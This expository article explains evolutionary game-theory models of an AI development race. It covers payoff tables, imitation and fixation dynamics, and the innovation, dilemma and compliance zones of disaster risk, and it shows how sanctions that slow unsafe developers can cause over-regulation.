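# Sanctions and voluntary safety pledges in models of an AI development race

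## The race model: players, payoffs and imitation

In an AI development race, companies, laboratories or states compete to be first to build some AI technology, and careful safety work slows them down. Some mathematical models of these races use evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviours spread through a population as its members imitate the successful ones. Researchers use these models to examine whether punishing developers who cut safety corners always helps.

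In these models, when skipping precautions carries little risk and delivers a useful technology sooner, developers as a group earn more by skipping them, and a penalty on every unsafe developer can eliminate that gain. The modellers call this over-regulation. They propose letting each developer decide whether to sign a safety pledge and punishing only the signers who break it. Both results follow from the rules of one small game.

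The game comes from The Anh Han of Teesside University, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a model because data on the race were not easily available. The 2020 journal version adds that belief in a race can have real consequences whether or not a race is under way. In this model, developers copy one another. The earlier *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead let each team choose any safety level from none to total and solved for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

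### The rules of the race

Two developers compete for domain supremacy, which means being the first to finish $W$ development steps in some field of AI. The field can be narrow. The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough* describes real competition as hundreds of separate races, some between companies and some between countries, with goals ranging from marketing software to military hardware.

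In every round, each developer chooses SAFE or UNSAFE. A developer who plays SAFE follows safety precautions, pays a cost $c$ and advances one step. A developer who plays UNSAFE skips the precautions, pays nothing and advances $s$ steps, where $s > 1$ is the speed advantage. Always playing SAFE takes $W$ rounds to finish, and always playing UNSAFE takes $W/s$. Developers don't have to know the finishing date in advance. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, treats $W$ as an average. After each round there is a fixed probability $\omega$ that the race needs another one, so it lasts $1/(1-\omega)$ rounds on average. An average of 100 rounds corresponds to $\omega = 0.99$.

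In each round of the race, the two developers share a fixed income $b$ from the market for intermediate products, in proportion to their speed. The first to finish also wins a prize $B$, which they split if they finish together.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) use $b = 4$, $c = 1$, $s = 1.5$, $W = 100$ and $B = 10{,}000$ in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, and these values are also the running example here. They give the developer in the left-hand column the following payoffs for one round.

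| Own choice | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | $b/2 - c = 1$ | $b/(s+1) - c = 0.6$ |
| UNSAFE | $sb/(s+1) = 2.4$ | $b/2 = 2$ |

In a single round, a developer earns more by choosing UNSAFE, whatever its rival does. Defection has the same advantage in the prisoner's dilemma, but there both players do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. Here two unsafe developers earn 2 each, while two safe ones earn 1 each. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) use the same four payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and note that game theorists call this ordering a Deadlock. Any reason for the developers to prefer safety has to come from outside the single-round payoffs.

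The disaster risk, $p_r$, is the probability that a developer who always skips precautions loses everything it has won, including both round income and the prize. A developer's own risk is proportional to the share of rounds it plays UNSAFE, so one who follows precautions half the time runs half the risk, and one who always follows them runs none. In the basic game, only the developer who took the risk loses anything in a disaster, and the payoffs do not include effects on the public.

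The 2019 version also includes a probability that a developer's unsafe work is discovered in a given round, in which case the developer earns nothing from that round. The 2021 paper leaves detection out because the simpler payoffs are enough to explain the results when the race is short. A race is short when the prize, divided by the number of rounds, is much larger than the income from one round. In the running example, the prize amounts to 100 per round, compared with a market income of 4. If the same prize took a million rounds to reach, it would add only 0.01 per round, and the race would be long, with the income from each round mattering most.

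### Payoffs over a whole race

The simplest version of the game has two strategies, always-safe (AS) and always-unsafe (AU), which play SAFE and UNSAFE respectively in every round. The probability that an always-unsafe developer avoids disaster is $p = 1 - p_r$. The payoffs below are per-round averages over the whole race.

| Own strategy | Rival is always-safe | Rival is always-unsafe |
|---|---|---|
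| Always-safe | $\frac{B}{2W} + \frac{b}{2} - c = 51$ | $\frac{b}{s+1} - c = 0.6$ |
| Always-unsafe | $p\left(\frac{sB}{W} + \frac{sb}{s+1}\right) = 152.4p$ | $p\left(\frac{sB}{2W} + \frac{b}{2}\right) = 77p$ |

Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds and split the prize, which gives each of them 50 per round plus a round income of 1. A safe developer who meets an unsafe one wins no prize and earns 0.6 per round. The unsafe developer finishes in about 67 rounds and, if no disaster strikes, takes the whole prize, worth 150 per round, plus an income of 2.4 per round. Two unsafe developers also finish in about 67 rounds but split the prize.

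The model averages payoffs over rounds because these races differ in length. Totals earned over 67 and 100 rounds are hard to compare, and a developer who finishes early has time left for something else. Dividing each total by its number of rounds gives a rate of income.

Using per-round averages instead of totals strongly affects how safe and unsafe development compare. Over a whole race, two safe developers would each collect 5,100 and two unsafe developers about 5,133, ignoring disaster. A disaster risk above about two-thirds of one per cent would erase the unsafe pair's lead. With per-round averages, the comparison is between 51 and $77p$, where $p$ is the chance of avoiding disaster, and the unsafe pair stays ahead until the risk reaches about 34 per cent. Nearly all of the collective benefit that the model attributes to unsafe development therefore comes from getting the prize sooner.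 Counting that benefit is reasonable if the winner can move straight on to another race of the same kind, but much less so if the prize comes only once.

In Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory version of the game, unsafe play does not shorten the race, and players compare total earnings. With a prize of 100 and nine rounds on average, two always-safe players expect 59 each and two always-unsafe players expect $68(1 - p_r)$ each, so a risk of only about 13 per cent is enough to make mutual safety the better outcome.

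The results also depend on which strategies the model includes. Han's group also studied a conditionally safe developer, who starts SAFE and then copies the rival's move from the previous round. Against an always-unsafe rival, this developer loses half a step in the first round and never makes it up. It earns about 1.98 per round, compared with 0.6 for an always-safe developer, but the rival still wins the prize, so adding this strategy changes little in a short race. Adding a developer who starts UNSAFE and then copies the rival changes more. Fernández Domingos and Han found that this developer beats an always-safe rival by exactly half a step, takes the whole prize and runs almost no risk, since it is unsafe only once. With that strategy available, always-safe was not an equilibrium at any of the risk levels they tested (10, 60 and 90 per cent). Where unconditional safety survives in the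 simpler model, it does so partly because that model includes so few strategies.

### How a strategy spreads

The payoffs show what each pairing earns, and the model uses imitation to determine which strategy developers end up using. This approach comes from evolutionary game theory, which began in 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price applied game theory to contests between animals. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) explains that an individual's payoff represents its fitness, which depends on what the rest of the population is doing. Just as fitter animals leave more offspring, developers with higher payoffs in the race model have more imitators, and no developer calculates an optimal plan.

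In a population of 100 development teams, each team races every other team in pairs and earns its average payoff across those races. Suppose the disaster risk is 0.6, so that $p = 0.4$, and 99 teams are always-safe while one is always-unsafe. The unsafe team beats every rival and earns $152.4 \times 0.4$, or about 61. Each safe team earns 51 against each of the other 98 safe teams and 0.6 against the unsafe one, for an average of about 50.5.

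Now a team looks at another and considers copying it. If the first earns $f_A$ and the second $f_B$, the probability that the first adopts the second's strategy is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(f_B - f_A)}}.$$

The intensity of selection, $\beta$, measures how strongly payoff differences drive copying. At $\beta = 0$ a team copies with probability one half, whatever the payoffs. In the example, a safe team that compares itself with the unsafe one has a 53 per cent chance of switching when $\beta = 0.01$ and a 74 per cent chance when $\beta = 0.1$, and it is almost certain to switch when $\beta = 1$. A team can also copy a strategy with a lower payoff than its own, but this becomes rarer as $\beta$ grows.

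Because copying involves chance, a single newcomer may die out even if its strategy pays well. The useful quantity is the fixation probability, the chance that one team with a new strategy ends up converting everybody. In a population of $Z$ teams it is

$$\rho = \left(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{Z-1} \prod_{j=1}^{i} e^{-\beta \Delta(j)}\right)^{-1},$$

where $\Delta(j)$ is the payoff lead of the new strategy over the old one at the moment when $j$ teams use it. If payoffs play no part, every product equals 1 and the formula gives $1/Z$, or 1 per cent for 100 teams. That is the benchmark for a strategy with no advantage. In the example, with $\beta = 0.1$, one unsafe team among 99 safe ones takes over the whole population about 65 per cent of the time. One safe team among 99 unsafe ones has a chance smaller than one in $10^{80}$.

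With imitation alone, the population would settle on one strategy and stay there, because no team would have a different strategy to copy. The model therefore adds mutation, in which a team occasionally tries another strategy at random. Han's group assumes that mutations are so rare that each new strategy either spreads to the whole population or disappears before the next one arises. The population then has at most two strategies at once and spends nearly all its time with every team using the same one. It moves between these uniform states, from all-safe to all-unsafe and perhaps back, and the fixation probabilities determine how often each move occurs.

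Over a long enough period, the population spends a definite share of its time in each uniform state. These shares are called the stationary distribution, and they are the model's main output. With two strategies, the shares are proportional to the two fixation probabilities, so in the example the population is all-unsafe practically all the time. When a chart in this literature gives the frequency of unsafe behaviour as 80 per cent, it means that under rare mutation the population spends about 80 per cent of its time in unsafe states, not that 80 firms in 100 are cutting corners at any given moment.

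Assuming that mutation is rare keeps the calculation manageable, but it does not match how people play the game in a laboratory. When Fernández Domingos and Han fitted an evolutionary model to their participants' choices, the best fit had a mutation rate of 5 per cent and very weak selection, with $\beta = 0.01$. At these values, several strategies coexist and takeovers by a single strategy are less clear-cut. The population can still lean the same way as in the example above, but the near-certain outcomes no longer hold.

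### Risk-dominance

For many purposes a single comparison can stand in for the whole calculation. Take two strategies, A and B, and ask which is more likely to take over a population of the other. From the fixation formula, the chance that A displaces B divided by the chance that B displaces A equals $e^{\beta S}$, where $S$ adds up A's payoff lead over every possible mixture, from one A-team to all but one. In a large population $S$ is positive exactly when

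$$\pi_{AA} + \pi_{AB} > \pi_{BA} + \pi_{BB},$$

where $\pi_{AB}$ is what A earns against B, and so on. When the inequality holds, A is risk-dominant over B. It amounts to asking which strategy earns more against a rival who is equally likely to be of either kind, and the answer does not depend on the intensity of selection, as long as there is some.

In the running example, always-safe scores $51 + 0.6 = 51.6$ and always-unsafe scores $152.4p + 77p = 229.4p$. At a disaster risk of 0.6, the unsafe score is 91.8, so unsafe play takes over more easily. At a risk of 0.9, the unsafe score is 22.9, so safe play has the advantage.

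The risk-dominant strategy can leave the whole population worse off. At a risk of 0.6, an all-safe population earns 51 per round and an all-unsafe one earns 30.8, yet imitation moves teams from safe to unsafe. Each team gains when it switches, and the loss comes later, when no safe rivals are left to beat. The model divides races into three zones of risk by comparing the strategy that spreads with the one that gives the group the highest payoff, and the whole argument about sanctions depends on this division.

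### What the model can and cannot show

A model of this kind can show that, under stated assumptions, a given behaviour spreads and a given penalty changes the outcome. It can also refute a general claim by providing a counterexample, such as a game in which penalties on corner-cutting sometimes lower the developers' joint earnings rather than always raising them. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play a version of the race. They consider the game useful because an experimenter can change the level of competition or a player's position and observe how the choices change, but they add that it does not fully represent a real AI company.

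The model cannot forecast what particular firms will do. Nobody has measured the disaster risk or the speed advantage for a real AI project, and the numbers in the running example are only illustrative. The model also assumes a large population of teams that copy one another freely, whereas only a handful of companies compete at the frontier, each with its own strategy, lawyers and reputation. Han's group also acknowledges that unsafe work that comes to light might lengthen the race by damaging trust in the technology, while the model holds $W$ fixed, and that a distant goal such as general-purpose AI might take several linked races, while the model has only one.

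The model's most serious omission for policy is harm to outsiders. In this game, "better for the group" means a higher average payoff for the racers, so a disaster that costs the developer its winnings has the same payoffs whether or not it also injures a million bystanders. When unsafe development is beneficial in the model, it benefits the developers, and it benefits everyone else only if their gains and losses move with the developers'.

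## When unsafe development needs regulating: three zones of risk

Whether a rule against unsafe development helps the racers depends on whether they earn more when all of them are safe than when all are unsafe, and on whether safe play spreads more easily by imitation than unsafe play. Safety begins to pay more at one level of disaster risk and to spread more easily at another. Between those levels, developers copy one another into the outcome that pays them less. In *To regulate or not*, Han and colleagues derive both levels and use them to divide races into three zones.

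### The two boundaries of a short race

When everybody plays SAFE, each team earns $\frac{B}{2W} + \frac{b}{2} - c$ per round. When everybody plays UNSAFE, each earns $(1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{2W} + \frac{b}{2}\right)$. In a short race the prize per round, $B/W$, is so much larger than $b$ and $c$ that the round income hardly matters. Without it, the safe population earns more when

$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1-p_r)\,\frac{sB}{2W}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

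Racers split the prize whether they all develop safely or all skip precautions. Unsafe racers collect it $s$ times as fast and keep it with probability $1-p_r$, so skipping precautions gives the group a higher payoff as long as $s(1-p_r)$ is greater than 1. This holds when $p_r$ is below $1 - 1/s$, the payoff boundary.

For imitation, the test is risk-dominance, which adds up what a strategy earns against one safe rival and one unsafe rival. An always-safe team wins half the prize against the safe rival and nothing against the unsafe one. An always-unsafe team wins the whole prize against the safe rival and half of it against the unsafe one. That is three times as much, and it arrives $s$ times as fast. Safe play therefore spreads more easily only when

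$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1-p_r)\,\frac{3sB}{2W}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

This is the imitation boundary. At a speed advantage of 1.5, the payoff boundary is 0.333 and the imitation boundary is 0.778.

Both formulas leave out the round income, but including it moves each boundary by less than half a percentage point. With the full payoffs, an all-safe population earns 51 per round and an all-unsafe one earns $77(1-p_r)$, so the exact payoff boundary is 0.338. The risk-dominance scores are 51.6 for always-safe and $229.4(1-p_r)$ for always-unsafe, so the exact imitation boundary is 0.775.

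### One race in each zone

The innovation zone lies below the payoff boundary, where unsafe play earns the racers more and spreads. The compliance zone lies above the imitation boundary, where safe play earns them more and spreads. The dilemma zone lies between the two boundaries, where safe play earns them more but unsafe play spreads. The table gives payoffs per round for one race in each zone, using the running example's values.

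| | Innovation zone, $p_r = 0.2$ | Dilemma zone, $p_r = 0.6$ | Compliance zone, $p_r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone safe | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Everyone unsafe | 61.6 | 30.8 | 7.7 |
| Unsafe team against a safe rival | 121.9 | 61.0 | 15.2 |
| Safe team against an unsafe rival | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Play that spreads | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |

At a risk of 0.2, a developer who always skips precautions loses everything one time in five. Skipping them still leads to the better outcome in the model, because the four successes come quickly enough to make up for the failure.

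At a risk of 0.6, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each team does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but both do worse when both are unsafe than when both are safe. The dilemma appears once the disaster risk applies to the whole race. A single round has no such dilemma, because two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones.

In the upper part of the dilemma zone, where the risk exceeds about 0.67, an unsafe team earns less against a safe rival than a safe team does, so an all-safe population can hold off a single unsafe newcomer. Unsafe play still has the advantage overall, because a safe team earns almost nothing once unsafe rivals are common. A regulator who got every team to play SAFE in such a race might be able to relax the rule for a while without unsafe play returning immediately. At a risk of 0.6, by contrast, the first unsafe newcomer would earn more than the safe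 teams around it.

In the compliance zone, safety spreads unaided only in the long run. Suppose all 100 teams are unsafe at a risk of 0.9. The first team to try safety earns 0.6 while its rivals earn 7.7, and about 17 others must join it before safe play earns more. With an intensity of selection of 0.1, one safe team converts the whole population about once in 6,600 attempts, compared with once in 100 for a strategy with no advantage or disadvantage. Safety eventually dominates because unsafe play almost never takes over a safe population, but a real industry that began with unsafe habits could wait a long time. Han's group suggests that incentives towards the better behaviour may help in both the compliance and innovation zones while developers are still exploring and do not yet reliably imitate success.

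### Why only the dilemma zone calls for a rule

Under imitation alone, a population facing no risk is all unsafe and earns 77 per round. As the risk rises, the payoff falls to 51 at the payoff boundary and to about 17 just below the imitation boundary. At the imitation boundary, safe play takes over and the payoff returns to 51.

A rule that made everyone safe, at no cost, would hold the payoff at 51 at every level of risk. At a risk of 0.6, it would raise the racers' earnings by about 20 per round. At 0.9 it would change nothing, because the population is already safe, and at 0.2 it would lower their earnings by 10.6 per round. This is why Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, hold that only the dilemma zone requires additional measures. These comparisons count only the racers' winnings. The gain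 from a rule is largest just below the imitation boundary, at about 34 per round. A regulator who places that boundary slightly too high imposes a costless rule on developers who would be safe anyway, while one who places it slightly too low withholds the rule where the racers need it most and leaves them in the model's worst outcome.

The dilemma zone has a width of $\frac{2}{3s}$, so it shrinks as the speed advantage $s$ from cutting corners grows, while the innovation zone expands. At $s = 5$, the highest value that Han's group examined, the payoff boundary is 0.8. Skipping precautions then gives the higher expected payoff in the model even when it brings a 79 per cent chance of losing everything.

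That result comes from averaging payoffs per round. If developers compared total earnings instead, the imitation boundary in the running example would fall only to about 66 per cent, while the payoff boundary would fall below 1 per cent. The innovation zone would almost vanish, and nearly every race with a risk below about 66 per cent would be a dilemma.

### Why copying the rival does not rescue safety

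In many repeated games, cooperation survives because players reciprocate. If a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, a cheater gains once but then faces a rival who no longer cooperates. The conditionally safe developer plays this role in the race model.

In a short race, this kind of retaliation barely hurts an unsafe developer, which keeps its half-step lead from the first round and still wins the whole prize. Before accounting for the risk of disaster, an always-unsafe developer earns 152.4 per round against an always-safe rival and 152.0 against a copier, because the copier takes away only some of the round income, a tiny part of the total payoff. Replacing always-safe developers with copiers lowers the exact imitation boundary from 0.775 to about 0.769.

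Copying has a larger effect in the newer evolutionary model by Fernández Domingos and Han, which includes a copier who starts UNSAFE and assumes a race of uncertain length with a much smaller prize. With fairly strong selection, always-unsafe developers dominate at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, copiers who start UNSAFE dominate at 60 per cent, and copiers who start SAFE dominate at 90 per cent. Of these three levels, copying goes with safe play only at 90 per cent. At 60 per cent, copiers who start UNSAFE keep copying each other's opening move and never play SAFE, so a population of them behaves just like an all-unsafe one, even though mutual safety would give both players higher payoffs.

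### More racers, wider dilemma

The payoff boundary is the same with more than two teams. $N$ teams split the prize $N$ ways whether they all play SAFE or all play UNSAFE, so comparing the two cases still means weighing speed against risk.

The imitation boundary moves up. A safe team now wins a share of the prize, $1/N$ of it, only if every one of its rivals is safe too. Unsafe teams share the prize among themselves, so an unsafe team takes all of it when the rest are safe, half when there is one other unsafe team, and so on down to $1/N$. Adding these shares gives $H_N = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}$. Safe play then spreads more easily only when

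$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{N H_N s}.$$

With two racers, $N H_N$ is 3, which gives the formula above. At a speed advantage of 1.5, the boundaries are as follows.

| Racers | Payoff boundary | Imitation boundary | Width of the dilemma zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.64 |

A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, and one is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones. In a crowded field the compliance zone nearly disappears, and developers will follow precautions by imitation only if skipping them is almost certain to ruin them. A regulator who applied the two-racer boundaries to a five-way race would wrongly expect safety to spread by itself at a risk of 0.85.

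This calculation assumes that every team is equally likely to race every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated races on networks. On a square grid, where each team races its four or eight nearest neighbours, the zones hardly changed. On scale-free networks, where a few teams have many rivals and most have few, unsafe play fell in almost all the settings they tried, which reduced the need for regulation. They suggest that a regulator might steer a whole industry by acting on a small, well-connected minority of teams. Technology firms differ greatly in how many markets they compete in, so the dilemma zone in the table above may be too wide for an industry with a few dominant companies.

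### When the race is long

The analysis so far assumes a single prize that outweighs the income of each round. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that existing models largely assume such winner-takes-all races, and that when institutions favour cooperation, AI development need not follow this pattern. Its examples of such institutions include shared safety benchmarks across laboratories and the Windfall Clause, a proposal for companies to share extraordinary AI profits more broadly.

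Han's group covers one alternative, the long race, in which the prize is so distant that developers care only about the income from each round. Speed then drops out of the payoff boundary. In its place comes the chance of discovery, $p_{fo}$, which is the probability that an unsafe developer is found out in a given round and earns nothing from it. Two unsafe developers collect the round's income between them unless both are found out, so safe play earns the racers more when

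$$p_r > 1 - \frac{b - 2c}{b\,(1 - p_{fo}^2)}.$$

The imitation boundary depends on whether the safe developers copy. The table gives the disaster risk above which each condition holds, for $b = 4$, $c = 1$ and $s = 1.5$.

| Chance of discovery per round | Safe play earns the racers more | Always-safe spreads more easily than always-unsafe | Copier spreads more easily than always-unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
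| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | any risk | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | any risk | any risk | any risk |

When unsafe development has a one-half chance of being discovered and a 0.1 risk of disaster, two unsafe developers earn 1.35 each per round and two safe ones earn 1. Always-safe developers still take over more easily, because an unsafe developer that is discovered loses its income to its safe rival. This reverses the dilemma, since safety spreads even though the developers would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator in this position should promote risk-taking, for instance by monitoring less. High detection also removes the dilemma by making safe play best for everyone, but the developers then earn less than they could have. If a discovered developer also loses its income for many later rounds, the long race behaves as if detection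 were certain, while the short race does not change.

There is reason to be cautious about the advice to promote risk-taking. The amounts are small, 0.35 per round in this case compared with 10 or 20 in the short race. Without monitoring or copying, the long race has an ordinary dilemma, in which unsafe play spreads between 0.50 and 0.64 although safe play would give a higher payoff.

The figures for copiers also depend on a payoff formula that assigns no disaster risk to a copier facing an always-unsafe rival, even though the copier plays UNSAFE in every round but the first. Han and colleagues also study disasters that wipe out both racers' earnings. In that case, the copier's boundary rises to coincide with the payoff boundary, and this form of the dilemma disappears. The same happens if the formula includes the disaster risk from the copier's own unsafe rounds.

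Adding developers to a long race hurts safety because they split a fixed market income, so each one's share shrinks while the cost of precautions stays the same. With an income of 4 and a cost of 1, four safe developers each make zero profit.

### What a regulator would have to know

To choose a policy, a regulator needs to know whether the race is short or long, how many teams are in it, how much time cutting corners saves and how likely doing so is to cause a disaster. An error in any of these can reverse the policy advice. A two-team race with a disaster risk of 0.45 lies in the dilemma zone if unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and in the innovation zone if they move twice as fast.

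Regulation can be the better choice even when the regulator does not know the disaster risk. Suppose a regulator can make every team develop safely at no cost, and considers every disaster risk from 0 to 1 equally likely. In the two-team running example, this rule gives the racers 51 per round, slightly more than the average of 48 they get from imitation alone. If the regulator can exclude risks above one half, imitation alone averages about 58 and the rule is worse. The better choice therefore depends on how much weight the regulator gives to the highest risks, and early in the life of a technology there is little evidence for choosing that weight.

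David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is extensively developed and widely used, by which time it is hard to control or change. Cimpeanu and colleagues cite this dilemma as a reason for modelling the race, since the data needed to tell which zone a real race is in do not exist yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the same difficulty with general-purpose AI, where acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

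In their 2020 paper on incentives, Han and colleagues suggest choosing the tool based on what the regulator knows about the risk. When the risk is unclear, they consider it more cautious to reward safe developers, because penalties can do damage if the race turns out to be in the innovation zone. When people can tell early that the risk is high, as with new aircraft models and medical products, they favour strong sanctions. In a short race, the regulator may learn the risk too late to act. In the running example, an always-unsafe team finishes in about 67 rounds, so a regulator who waits to see how often such teams meet disaster finds out only after someone has won.

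## What happens when every unsafe developer is punished

A regulator who cannot tell which zone a race is in might penalise unsafe development wherever it occurs. This sanction is unconditional because it ignores both the level of risk and anything the developer has promised. In a short race, its effect depends mainly on how much it slows the unsafe developer. It changes little if the unsafe developer stays in front, but if it puts a safe rival in front, it can remove unsafe development at almost every level of risk, including levels at which developers earn more by being unsafe.

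### Why small fines fail

The baseline race model by Han and colleagues already contains a mild penalty, the loss of a round's income whenever unsafe work is discovered. In the running example, an unsafe developer racing a safe rival earns 152.4 per round, of which 150 comes from the prize. Even if its unsafe work were discovered in every round, it would lose less than 2 per cent of its earnings. The safe rival would collect the forfeited income, but the imitation boundary would fall only from 0.775 to 0.76, because the unsafe developer would still finish first.

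With the same payoffs and a disaster risk of 0.6, always-unsafe leads always-safe by about 40 in the risk-dominance test. A fine counts twice in that test, once for each kind of rival, so it has to exceed about 20 per round before safety spreads more easily. The two developers together earn only 4 per round from the market. Over a race of 67 rounds, the fine would total about 1,340, or 13 per cent of the prize. Fines set in proportion to current revenue would be far too small.

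### Taking speed instead of income

Han and colleagues therefore study penalties that slow the unsafe developer down. They add a third strategy, the punisher (PS), which plays SAFE in every round. If its rival plays UNSAFE, the punisher cuts the rival's speed by $s_\beta$ from the next round on and gives up $s_\alpha$ of its own speed to do so. The punisher then moves at $1 - s_\alpha$ and the unsafe developer at $s - s_\beta$. Both cuts last for the rest of the race and do not grow if the rival plays UNSAFE again. A developer with zero speed makes no progress, and a negative speed means the punishment destroys work the developer has already done.

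This is a peer sanction, since one racer imposes it on another. Han and colleagues suggest that a company could slow a rival by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to share knowledge or collaborate with it. They do not estimate how much such acts would slow either company, so the sizes of the speed cuts are hypothetical, as is the disaster risk.

In an institutional sanction, a body outside the race imposes the cut. Han and colleagues give the European Union and the United Nations as examples in their paper on voluntary commitments. Because the institution isn't in the race, $s_\alpha$ disappears. The model also includes no cost for detecting unsafe work or enforcing the penalty.

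### One race against a punisher

Suppose that punishing an unsafe developer slows the punisher by only $s_\alpha = 0.3$ steps per round and slows the unsafe developer by $s_\beta = 1$. In the first round the punisher has nothing to react to, so it completes one step and the unsafe developer completes 1.5. After that, the punisher completes 0.7 steps per round and the unsafe developer 0.5. The punisher takes the lead in the fourth round and finishes all 100 steps after about 142 rounds, when the unsafe developer has completed about 72.

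At a disaster risk of 0.2, a punisher facing an unsafe developer wins the whole prize, worth about 70 per round over a race of that length. Market income brings the punisher's total to 71.5 per round, while the unsafe developer earns only its market income of 1.7. Two punishers have nothing to punish, so they earn 51 each, the same as two always-safe developers.

| Own strategy | Rival is a punisher | Rival is always-unsafe |
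|---|---|---|
| Punisher | 51 | 71.5 |
| Always-unsafe | 1.7 | 61.6 |

A punisher earns more than an unsafe developer against either kind of rival, so punishers spread as soon as one appears. Once they have taken over, every team earns 51 per round instead of 61.6, even though each gained by switching. This loss to the racers as a group is over-regulation.

At a disaster risk of 0.6, the only payoff that changes much is the one for two unsafe developers, which falls to 30.8. Punishers still spread, but this time the group is better off. Punishers win because they are faster than their rivals, and the speeds do not depend on how dangerous the technology is. A speed cut strong enough to prevent unsafe development in the dilemma zone therefore also suppresses risk-taking in the innovation zone.

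A punisher earns 71.5 against an unsafe rival but only 51 against a safe one, because slowing the unsafe rival lets the punisher win the whole prize. A developer with this power would therefore profit from using it on safe rivals as well. Han and colleagues acknowledge that companies may slow competitors for bad reasons, using methods such as cyber-attacks, but in their model only safe developers can punish, and only in response to unsafe play. In a real industry, someone would have to check whether an accusation of unsafe development was true.

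### The effect in each zone

The population contains always-safe developers, always-unsafe developers and punishers, and the three strategies tend to replace one another in a cycle. Unsafe developers take over an always-safe population, and punishers then take over from the unsafe developers. Once no one plays unsafe, punishers and always-safe developers earn the same, so an always-safe newcomer has a 1 in 100 chance of replacing the punishers by luck. If that happens, unsafe developers can take over again.

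With cuts of 0.3 and 1 and an intensity of selection of 1, the population spends about 98 per cent of its time in the punisher stage, whether the disaster risk is 0.2 or 0.6. It is all-unsafe for about 1 per cent of the time and all-safe without punishers for another 1 per cent. If there were no punishers, it would be all-unsafe practically all the time.

In the compliance zone, Han and colleagues find that punishment does not change the long-run outcome, since safe behaviour prevails there anyway. But it can make an industry that starts out unsafe become safe much sooner. At a risk of 0.9 and an intensity of selection of 0.1, a lone always-safe team almost never converts an unsafe population. A lone punisher with cuts of 0.3 and 1 succeeds almost every time, because it earns 71.5 while the unsafe teams around it earn less than 8.

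In the dilemma zone, punishment reduces unsafe play, and it does so most when the punisher loses little speed and the unsafe developer loses a lot. In the innovation zone, the same combination produces the unwanted result. Han and colleagues find that unsafe play declines there when the punisher keeps some speed and ends up faster than its rival. Apart from the small lead from the first round, that requires

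$$s_\beta - s_\alpha > s - 1.$$

The difference between the two cuts must exceed the speed the unsafe developer gained by skipping precautions. At $s = 1.5$ that gain is 0.5, so cuts of 0.3 and 1 meet this condition because they differ by 0.7.

With these cuts, Han and colleagues report that safe play is abundant in a large part of the innovation zone. For their payoffs and an intensity of selection of 1, that part covers disaster risks from about 4 per cent to the payoff boundary at 34 per cent. Below 4 per cent, unsafe play persists because a lone punisher earns less than the unsafe teams around it, which earn up to 77 per round, so punishers seldom spread. Within the range, the loss to the racers falls from about 23 per round at the lowest risk to zero at the payoff boundary.

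### When punishing is as costly as being punished

Over-regulation depends on the punishment being cheap. If the punisher loses as much speed as it takes away, so that $s_\alpha = s_\beta$, the unsafe developer keeps its lead of $s - 1$ steps per round. It still wins as long as it can move at all, but more slowly. After the first round it has $W - s$ steps left, which it covers at a speed of $s - s_\alpha$, so the race lasts

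$$r = 1 + \frac{W - s}{s - s_\alpha} = \frac{W - s_\alpha}{s - s_\alpha}$$

rounds. Counting only the prize, two punishers earn $\frac{B}{2W}$ per round each, and a punisher who meets an unsafe developer earns nothing. An unsafe developer earns $(1-p_r)\frac{sB}{2W}$ against its own kind and $(1-p_r)\frac{B}{r}$ against a punisher. Punishers spread more easily when

$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{2W} + \frac{B}{r}\right), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s + 2W/r}.$$

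With no cut, $r$ is $W/s$ and the formula reduces to the ordinary imitation boundary. The table shows the effect of larger cuts at a speed advantage of 1.5.

| Speed that each side loses | Rounds until the unsafe developer wins | Punishers spread more easily above a risk of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | 395 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 or more | nobody finishes | 0.33 |

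The longer the race lasts, the less the prize is worth per round to the unsafe developer, and the lower the risk at which punishers have the advantage. Both the preprint by Han and colleagues and the journal version mistakenly state the opposite, that the condition is easier to meet when $r$ is smaller. Their advice to slow the unsafe developer as much as possible still agrees with the formula, because larger cuts to its speed make $r$ larger.

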